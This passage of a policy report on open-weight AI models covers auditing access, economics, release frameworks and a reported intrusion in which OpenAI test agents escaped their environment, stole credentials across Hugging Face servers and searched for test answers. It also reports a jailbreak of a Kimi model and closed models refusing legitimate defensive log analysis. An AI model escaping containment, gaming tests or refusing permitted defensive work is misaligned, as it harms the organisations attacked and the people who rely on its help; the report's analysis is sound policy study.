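| Trace a fault to the training data | No | No |

Hardware costs limit who can do this research, especially on models as large as Kimi K3. Michaelov and colleagues point to a partial solution, the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models on shared computers.

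### What weights leave out, and what closed developers could offer

The last row of the table shows an important limit. Researchers have found hateful material and sexual images of children in widely used training datasets by examining the data directly, and nobody could have compiled the same evidence from a model's weights. Tse and colleagues, who list reproducibility among the benefits of open release, concede that weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training. Fully open models such as Pythia and OLMo suit that kind of work better.

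A full audit therefore needs more than the published weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from "white-box" access to the weights and internal activity. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Publishing the weights provides white-box access but not outside-the-box access.

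A closed developer could give selected auditors all of this without publishing anything. An auditor could practise on a mock version of the model, then send an analysis to the developer's servers, which would run it on the real model and return the results. Where this is too restrictive, auditors could work in a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already govern financial auditors and could apply here. Certain internal measurements might allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, a technical problem that remains unsolved.

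*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, the weakest form, which shows how a system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than stronger forms. This is a good point about hosted products, since an auditor who examined only the weights would miss the filters that customers encounter. But the paper leaves open when auditors need stronger access, so it is compatible with most of what Casper, Ezell and colleagues recommend.

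Structured access is better before release, when an auditor's findings can still change the decision, and it can include the training data. But the developer chooses who gets access, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues note that developers have strong incentives to restrict access unless the law requires it. Critics the developer would never have invited can still study a model if its weights are published.

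### Whether scrutiny leads to repairs

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July from technology companies, says that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security", because many people can identify a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards. Ordinary software improves in a similar way when somebody finds a flaw and tells the maker, who publishes a corrected version. The letter cites the record of open-source software but gives no example of a model that became safer this way.

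Outsiders do find faults in safeguards. Independent tests of TAR, the tamper-resistance method, exposed failures that its inventors' tests had missed, and a later version of the TAR paper made a more modest claim. These corrections gave people a more accurate view of the safeguard, which is valuable, but they didn't produce a safeguard that works.

Reporting a fault doesn't guarantee a response, either. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, an AI security company, got past the safeguards of one of Moonshot's open Kimi models in 2026. Mindgard said it had told Moonshot and heard nothing back. Moonshot didn't answer CBS News either, so it may have been working on a fix without saying so. Mindgard's researcher manipulated the model's instructions without changing its weights, so this weakness might well have been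 found in a closed model too.

Even a developer willing to fix a model's flaws has a harder job than a software maker, because a flaw in a program is often confined to a few lines of code, while a model's flaws can be spread across its weights. Developers usually train the model on examples of the failure, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues warn that this can leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones. They expect that studying a model's internal workings will allow more precise corrections.

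Users then have to install the corrected model. A hospital has good reason to do so, though it may have to repeat any fine-tuning it did on its own records. Outside scrutiny can therefore make open models safer for honest users over time, mainly by improving the next release, but it does little about people who keep the old version to misuse it. A published weakness may even remain useful to attackers longer in an open model than in a closed one.

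In the statement Anthropic published three days after the letter, Dario Amodei disputes that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The letter's wording was more cautious than the claim he disputes, and he offers no evidence on safeguards.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most cited evidence that open models help defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of internal servers. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, explains that OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills when the models escaped the test environment. They were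 searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face knew none of this when it began investigating. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, had flagged the intrusion. Staff had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, including decoys. They first sent the logs to closed models through commercial services. But the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

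The company switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open model, and ran it on its own servers. It says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later technical account in which the company says open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in particular, helped it decipher most of the code the agent had encrypted. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, also said the closed models had been slower and more expensive.

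Mint's title gives GLM-5.2 too much credit. Jernite said the model helped his team contain the attack very quickly, and knowing which credentials the agent had touched must have been useful. But by Hugging Face's own account, the monitoring system detected the intrusion, and ending it also meant closing the flaws, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

GLM-5.2 was useful for two reasons, and only the first depended on open weights. Running the model locally kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company, which a hosted service could not have done. The second reason was that the model did not refuse to read attack code, which is equally useful to criminals. A hosted copy would probably have read it too, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in the SaferAI tests.

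A closed model could also have been more helpful if Hugging Face had been vetted in advance. After the incident, OpenAI admitted the company to a "trusted access program" for defenders, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. If Hugging Face had already belonged to such a program, the refusals might not have been a problem, though it would still have had to send its credentials outside the company. But vetting takes time, and a small firm may not think to apply until after a break-in. The Indian Express notes that security researchers had complained about restrictive safeguards before this incident, so Hugging Face's experience was not an isolated case.

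People at the company have drawn different lessons from the incident. The disclosure advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines and says that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, went further on X and called for all defenders to have more powerful models without restrictions. The incident supports the disclosure's advice better than it supports Delangue's call. One well-equipped defender benefited from an open model against an attacker running on closed ones. This single case can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has such a model.

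### Who can repair the damage, and how quickly

The industry letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is a weaker claim than the one Amodei attributes to it, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A hospital may need a good model to defend its network and still be worse off in a world where every criminal has one too. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly people can repair the weaknesses that attackers exploit:

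| What needs protection | Who can act | How fast | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An online service | The company that runs it | Days, in Hugging Face's case | Mainly that company |
| Software that customers install | The maker, then each customer | Days for a fix, sometimes much longer to install it | Both |
| People whom offenders depict in sexual images | Platforms, by removing copies | Usually after the harm | Mostly the victims |
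| A population exposed to a new virus | Governments, drug companies and health services | Years, in Amodei's estimate | The public |

The letter's argument is strongest in cyber security. OpenAI's agent got out of its test environment by exploiting a then-unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI identified the attack on 19 July, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. By 28 July JFrog had published a new version, and Willison counted eight separate vulnerabilities in its release notes (*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026). A software maker can find a flaw with the same search an attacker would use, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

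Nine days is still a long time compared with the attack, in which the agent gained administrator rights over several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours. Capable models help defenders most when defenders can search their own systems before anyone else does. Organisations that can't update quickly gain less, because a better model finds more flaws than their staff can fix. Open weights also have an advantage in this field because defenders can use them without being vetted, and there are far too many defenders for developers to vet each one.

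Cybersecurity Dive reports that Hugging Face and 36 other companies founded an alliance in July to press this case. The alliance wants openness to come with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, evaluation and "rapid remediation". Developers can realistically fix software under attack quickly, but not a model that attackers have already downloaded to help them.

Having a comparable model barely helps people defend themselves against fake sexual images. A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her can't protect herself by running the same image model. Detection software can help platforms find copies, but other people may have seen them by then.

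Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas defence would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Vaccine design can be fast, and US regulators authorised the first of those vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. But trials, manufacturing and vaccinating whole populations took much longer than design, and people kept dying in the meantime. A better language model might shorten the design stage without speeding up the others much.

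His claim about the speed of attack has less support. The 2025 trial found no clear benefit from AI, although it tested older models and people without laboratory training. Even so, his argument doesn't depend on a large difference in speed, because a mistake in this field could kill millions of people.

Defenders in biology also have less need for open weights. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories are fairly few and easy to identify, so an AI company could give them supervised access to a capable closed model. Open weights would still help laboratories that a foreign company refuses to serve, or that can't send patients' data abroad. An open model with dangerous biological knowledge filtered out would meet some of these needs, but not the needs of researchers working on the most dangerous viruses.

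Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model would help attackers or defenders more. Testing can show how much a model helps an attacker and whether it also speeds up the design of a vaccine or a software fix. It can't show how long a health service would take to vaccinate a country, or a hospital to update its machines. If the people who decide on the release guess wrong about those delays, others would bear the harm.

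## What open weights do for competition, cost and independence

Supporters of open weights make four economic claims, and each needs its own evidence. They argue that open weights lower prices, because many companies can host the same model and compete for customers; that they make it easier to start a business, because a newcomer can adapt a finished model instead of training one; and that they leave customers less dependent on a single supplier. The most ambitious claim is that open weights spread power more widely.

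Even some sellers of closed models accept part of this. In July 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said users pay only for the computing power to run them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

### What customers pay

The best evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one interface. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) matched OpenRouter's daily prices and traffic from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores, using the lowest price when several hosts offered the same model. They estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for paid API access to language models.

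Open models cost an average of $0.23 per million input tokens, weighted by use, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Yet open models handled only about 21% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue.

Competition between hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies hosted DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Customers could buy Claude Sonnet 4 through five channels, all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Hosts also don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid.

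The averages compare models of different quality. Weighted by use, open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on the GPQA science questions, and some customers may need the better performance. Nagle and Yue also think cheap open models probably hold down the prices of closed ones, but they couldn't measure this.

If open models are so much cheaper, it is surprising that people don't use them more. Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open rival beat on both price and benchmark score. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA at $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 67% at $2.00. They calculated that moving all such traffic to the better open model would have cut spending by about 71%. They then applied this to an estimate of the whole market in 2025:

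$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion

This saving is hypothetical and rests on the strong assumption that the other 99% of the market resembles OpenRouter. The estimate also assumes that a model with a higher benchmark score is better. Nagle and Yue list several things that benchmarks leave out, including reliability, legal accountability and the cost of rewriting software built around one model's habits. Customers who pay ten times as much may have good reasons, though others are misinformed, such as those who fear that a Chinese model on their own computers will send their data abroad. Nagle, who is advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, says in a post for the foundation, *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, that researchers still need to learn how organisations weigh safety and reliability.

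The reverse calculation comes closer to measuring what open models save people now. Without open models, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in 2025 for closed models at least as good. That estimate excludes people who run models privately, and it assumes that closed developers wouldn't have raised their prices.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, and concluded that customers respond little to price. But the study compared different models, and the cheaper ones are often weaker, so the result can't show how use would change if a model became cheaper without getting worse.

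### When running a model yourself pays

Suppose a firm wants to run its own copy of the larger gpt-oss model, which needs one 80 GB processor. The protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues, from autumn 2026, assumed that renting an H100 costs just under $4 an hour. Renting one around the clock at $4 costs

$4 × 730 hours = $2,920 a month

The firm pays this even if nobody uses the model. A paid service charges by the token, so its cost depends on use. The table applies Nagle and Yue's average prices:

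| Tokens a month | Rented processor | Open model from a host ($0.23 per million) | Closed model ($1.86 per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $2,920 | $23 | $186 |
| 1 billion | $2,920 | $230 | $1,860 |
| 5 billion | $2,920 | $1,150 | $9,300 |

The rented processor becomes cheaper than the closed model at about 1.6 billion tokens a month. For it to be cheaper than the hosted open model, the firm would have to process 12.7 billion tokens a month, or about 4,800 every second, day and night, and one processor might not be fast enough. Hosts can charge so little because their many customers together keep the processors busy.

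These figures are rough. The token prices are summer 2025 averages over many models and cover only input. In November 2025, OpenAI charged eight times as much for GPT-5's output as for its input, so a firm that generates long answers would break even sooner. The cost of staff and spare processors would delay the break-even point.

Self-hosting the largest models costs much more. The 64 processors that Mozilla recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $187,000 a month at the same hourly rate. A firm would need to process some 100 billion tokens a month for this to cost less than using the average closed model. Self-hosting therefore suits firms with heavy, steady use or with data that must stay on their own machines. Other users save money mainly by choosing among hosts.

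### Counting users

Researchers estimate the use of open models from downloads and from traffic through marketplaces, which can give very different answers. Estimates of the Chinese share, for example, range from 17% to 73%:

| Source | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Hugging Face downloads of all kinds of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 | 17% |
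| Lambert and Brand | All Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Lambert and Brand | Tokens processed by the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% |

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records for 851,000 models, including image and speech models. They counted at most one download per user per day. They also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because much of that traffic is automatic. For instance, the program vLLM downloads the old model OPT-125M whenever it runs certain tests of its own software, although hardly anyone uses the model.

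The 17% is low partly because this ranking credits a repackaged model to whoever repackaged it. Unaffiliated users and online groups together account for 58% of these downloads, and some of what they distribute is Qwen or DeepSeek in another format.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. The totals include every request for a model's files. The report comes from the ATOM Project, which argues for more American investment in open models.

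Repeated automatic downloads probably affect which company appears to lead. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has had several times as many downloads as DeepSeek, many of them of its smallest models. Longpre and colleagues, who removed most repeats, found that DeepSeek had 9.6% of recent models' downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. Both teams still found that Chinese developers overtook American ones in 2025.

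These download counts don't show how many people use each copy, and they leave out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, which many people in China use.

Traffic on OpenRouter is closer to actual use, but its customers are unusual because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, while many large companies buy directly from a developer. Private use doesn't appear. Longpre and colleagues add that the figures are skewed towards models that customers can't easily buy elsewhere. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that some of the models are free, which may attract traffic that would disappear if they charged. Shares can also change quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was processing 27% of the open-model tokens.

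The 2025 figures are already out of date. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together handled 55% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 but only 33% in June, with DeepSeek in the lead. Not all the rest went to open models, since other companies sell closed ones too. Token share is also a poor measure of revenue, because the cheapest models often handle the tasks that use the most tokens.

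Open models look more popular in surveys than in traffic data. According to PyTorch, a review that Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation's research arm reports that about 63% of companies use open models. Their share of traffic can still be small, because a company counts as a user even if it runs one small model for one task. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), urges policymakers to find out how people deploy Chinese models before acting.

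### Where newcomers can enter

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the economic reasoning behind the claim that open weights make entry easier. It defines openness as whatever makes it cheaper for another company to adapt an AI model to a given quality. Price is treated separately: a company that earns θ per unit of use and pays the developer a fee w keeps θ − w. A developer can help newcomers by making its model easier to adapt, by charging less, or both. The paper assumes that openness lowers the cost of adaptation, so evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

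Newcomers have entered some parts of the business. Companies accounted for 69% of Hugging Face downloads up to 2022 but 37% in 2025, while the share of independent users rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mostly compress or reformat other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the latest year that Longpre and colleagues studied. Hosting is also open to newcomers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has sixteen suppliers.

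Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and published weights don't remove that cost for somebody who wants to build a rival from scratch. In Nagle and Yue's data, every heavily used model, open or closed, came from a company.

### Why companies give weights away

Releasing a model's weights brings in little money directly, because other hosts can undercut the developer. In one week of September 2025, customers spent about $76,000 on DeepSeek's models through OpenRouter, more than on any other developer's open models. They spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's closed models.

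Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness. They found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs in the same period, so developers must expect something later. Outside observers suggest several motives:

- *Selling something else.* Nvidia sells the processors that hosts need, and it also publishes its own open models. Alibaba rents out cloud computing, so a popular Qwen can bring it customers.
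- *Adoption and trust.* ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies gave up revenue in return for users around the world and a recognised brand.
- *Weakening rivals.* If customers can get a good model free, closed developers can't charge as much for theirs. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* attributes this motive to Meta.
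- *Making up for scarce processors.* Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say that China's government supports open weights partly to offset a shortage of computing power. Foreign hosts can serve foreign customers on their own machines. A widely used model also gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for.

These motives can weaken. Meta's Llama accounted for 44% of new derivative models in August 2024, but only 11% by February 2026. It also accounted for 37% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025. Meta released Llama 4 that April, and by August no Llama model was among OpenRouter's ten most used open models.

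Dawn reported in mid-2026 that Meta had stepped back from championing openness. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* notes that Meta still signed the July industry letter against banning open weights. The retreat makes commercial sense because Meta was paying for models that fewer people used, while Chinese companies were already supplying free alternatives to its rivals' products.

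Alibaba has had more to gain from staying open. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, nearly twice Llama's total, and accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. Much of this comes from small models. Six Qwen3 models with at most eight billion weights had about as many downloads that month as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

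Alibaba publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed. Small open models are cheap to train and may attract developers who later pay for a larger one. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the company announced plans in September 2026 for models with 5 to 10 trillion weights. Publishing a model of that size would cost Alibaba more in lost sales than publishing a small one, and would attract fewer users because hardly anyone could run it.

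### Whether open weights spread power

Developers can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. Supporters therefore argue that the more people have capable open-weight models, the less any company or government can control who uses AI.

Longpre and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how concentrated downloads are. They used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

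HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index is 0.20 if five developers have 20% each, and 0.65 if one has 80% and the other four have 5% each. Before late 2022, concentration was high, with Google, Meta and OpenAI together having 40–60% of downloads. It then fell sharply as thousands of people began adapting Stable Diffusion, and rose again in 2025 with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen.

Power in AI depends on computing capacity as well as downloads. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union 5–6%. CEPA, a think tank, argues that computing power now matters more than the models themselves because Chinese and American models are so close in capability. Most people's access to hardware has hardly changed. Models downloaded in 2025 had a mean of 20.8 billion weights but a median of only 406 million, so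 a small number of users with powerful machines account for the high mean. A firm that rents processors still depends on a cloud company, though it can move its weights to another one.

The other objection is that a few Chinese companies now make most of the leading open models. An article in Lawfare compares their models to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in poorer countries. It notes that Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. It argues that open weights similarly help a supplier enter a market, because they are useless without chips, software and services.

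The comparison is only partly convincing. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen or charge more for it, and the model also runs on American processors. But Alibaba still controls what the next model can do and whether to publish it. That matters most to organisations that have built a great deal on one family of models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Qwen.

Open weights have therefore spread the ability to use and adapt AI much more than the ability to create it.

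### Losing access to a closed model

In early June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, Dawn reports. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. According to a second article in Lawfare, US export controls had previously covered chips, and the order to Anthropic was the first to apply them to a model.

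FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says that the government imposed controls on Anthropic because of the models' hacking abilities, and had removed the controls by 9 July. But businesses had learned that they could lose a model overnight for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. The co-founder of a music company told Dawn that losing Fable made him realise the model was "almost like a drug".

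Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American controls and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare describes both releases as responses to the controls. Z.ai's advertising may have been a response, but training a model like GLM-5.2 takes longer than a day. The fall in the big American companies' share of OpenRouter traffic isn't clear evidence of a reaction either, because the figures cover the six months from January and the controls came near the end of that period.

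A company can protect itself against this risk without owning its model. It can write its software to work with several models and keep a tested open one in reserve. The reserve model may be weaker, but a hospital or bank could keep working with it.

### Losing the supply of new open models

Users can keep running an open-weight model they have downloaded even if its developer withdraws it, but they can't be sure of getting a successor. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could cover the weights of its largest models. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary published that month by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open weights. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed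 AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, says that Indian businesses using DeepSeek and Qwen face uncertainty about future releases. A developer could also stop releasing weights for purely commercial reasons.

Losing access to new open-weight releases would hurt users more slowly than losing a closed model. A law firm that uses Qwen to sort documents could keep using it for years. A security team would suffer much sooner, because it would be using an old model against attackers with newer ones. Fine-tuning can improve an old model somewhat, but not enough to match a new generation.

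Other countries could make up part of the shortfall. Lambert and Brand found that six months after its release, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model had 20 times as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had at the same age. People will therefore adopt an American open model if it is good enough. Europe has less to fall back on. The Centre for Future Generations says Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders and cost more per token.

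The Centre wants the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement to European developers of open-weight models. It would let governments choose closed models where those are clearly better, because poor public services could discredit the effort. European taxpayers would in effect be buying insurance, whose value depends on whether the developers they support can keep up.

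## How developers decide what to release

Developers decide whether to release new open models mostly by their own rules. Özcan and colleagues say the industry has no common standard for when to publish weights. In 2026 a few companies publicly explained their decisions, including which forms of access short of full publication they had considered.

### Options short of publication

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), Thinking Machines, the American company that makes the open model Inkling, proposes widening access in stages. A developer might first give access to a small group of defenders, then open the hosted model to everyone, and eventually publish the weights. At each stage it would choose the most open option the evidence supports, so it might never publish the weights.

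| Option | What people gain | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access for selected defenders | Time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model | Choose users, filter, monitor, withdraw |
| Hosted access for the public | Ordinary use | Filter, monitor, withdraw |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A version adapted to their own data | Monitor, withdraw, and filter to some extent |
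| Weights for vetted researchers | Study of the model's internal workings | Choose users, and supervise them if the weights stay on its premises |
| Download for approved applicants | Private, offline use | Choose who gets the first copies |
| Full publication | All of this, for anyone with the hardware | Set licence terms and hope that people follow them |

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted organisations before wider release. Thinking Machines compares this to how security researchers privately tell a software maker about a flaw before publishing it.

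With hosted fine-tuning, customers supply the data and the training method while the provider keeps the weights. A hospital using such a service still has to send its records to someone else's computers, the provider can still withdraw the model, and no rival host can offer it more cheaply. Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service called Tinker, therefore overstates the case when it says this approach captures "most of the benefits of openness". Customers can also use fine-tuning to train away refusals, as the early experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Thinking Machines accepts that the service permits more misuse than plain hosted access.

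Hosting a model before releasing its weights can also show the developer how people misuse it while there is still time to respond. Casper and colleagues suggest that malicious customers would have little reason to disguise harmful fine-tuning data at this stage, because a developer looking for realistic evidence wouldn't block it. That seems optimistic, since someone planning a serious crime would rather not leave a record with the company, and can wait for the weights if the company has announced a release date. The developer is therefore likely to learn more about casual misuse than about determined attackers.

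### Inkling

According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines published the full weights of its first model, Inkling, at launch on 15 July, but held back those of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. A smaller model isn't automatically safer to publish, since more people can run it.

The company asked whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond that of open models already available. It ran its own tests of dangerous knowledge and misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages, and gave four outside organisations early access. It also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them again. The results were comparable with those of existing open models, so the company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

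Thinking Machines did better than most developers of open models by reporting that it tested a version without refusals. But its statement gives no scores and mentions no extra training in biology or hacking, which OpenAI used when testing gpt-oss. The accompanying documents add little. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and the description of the training data almost empty.

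The conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling was not among the most capable models. Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai could not use the same argument for GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own ExploitBench tests of browser attacks, the model scored 54.4%, well ahead of Kimi K3 (32.2%) but behind the best American models (76–78%).

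In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says that it developed faster than the company expected. But Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended. Z.ai's choice of training tasks thus helped create the problem it faced at release.

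Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would delay the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Tse and colleagues, in the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, describe a release in three steps. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, Z.ai then opened broader hosted access, and finally it published the weights. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's launch post, which already listed access through the company's programming interface, its coding subscription and its development program ZCode, so the first two steps must have come close together. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai kept sensitive functions for the vetted partners.

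The weights came out on 25 August, according to noze, an Italian technology firm. That was eleven days after the announcement and about three days early. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told eWeek that, to his knowledge, no Chinese company had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before.

It is hard to say how much the eleven days achieved. Z.ai says that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Axios describes over 1,000 of these as critical or high in severity, whereas SemiAnalysis gives 1,097 and calls them "medium-to-high". Neither says how many of the flaws the software's makers had fixed by 25 August. Organisations that update slowly would have needed more than eleven days anyway.

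Z.ai also set the length of the delay before it had finished its evaluations. A company can still hold back a model if it finds a problem, but a public promise to release it makes that harder. The model card reports benchmark scores but no safety evaluation results, so outsiders can't tell what findings would have led Z.ai to stop the release.

OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models' strongest hacking abilities, and this requirement has no planned end date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning could still be right even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Registration gives developers more control than a short delay does, but it excludes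 defenders who haven't registered when they need help. Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their framework in November 2026, three months after the release of GLM-5.3, and they use that release as an example of good practice. The example shows what the framework would allow, but it can't show that Z.ai followed the framework when releasing the model. The framework is voluntary and covers only open models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match those of frontier models.

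Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four factors:

- *Deployment environment* is where people run the model and under what constraints. For an open model this could be a bank, a clinic or a private computer with no supervision.
- *Threat source* is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, including attackers, faults in the model and human error. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, from skilled developers with a single server, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's own.
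- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do without its safeguards. The most important abilities are bottlenecks, the ones an attacker could not do without.
- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand and recover from harm. Companies that check orders for synthetic DNA contribute to it, as do people who know how to spot misinformation.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb. The framework asks for an overall judgement and provides no formula or separate pass mark for each factor. The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

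| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that others have modified | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protective measures | Limits access or widens it in stages while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of biological or cyber danger | Suspends or postpones release and evaluates again |

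The yellow zone is awkward for open weights because many of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable, such as monitoring and restricted access, stop working once the weights are public. Unless the developer retrains the model, waiting can only give the developer more evidence, give defenders time to prepare, or let rivals release models that make this one less significant. Before publishing a yellow model's weights, a developer should be able to say which of these has happened.

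The framework also includes an argument for setting lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. Publication removes the developer's controls and gives all four kinds of actor access to the model at once, so the same capability is more likely to cause harm in an open model.

This is a good argument, though Tse and colleagues acknowledge that closed developers' controls sometimes fail and that few people can run the largest open models. Outside researchers may also find threats and develop defences, in which case developers could raise the threshold again.

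The framework is less clear about how its lower threshold fits with its advice on testing. It advises developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it. This test already accounts for the removal of safeguards, so a developer that runs it should lower the threshold further only because the model will have a wider range of users and the developer can't intervene after release. Lowering it for the removal of safeguards as well would count the same danger twice.

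### Trying the framework on a hypothetical model

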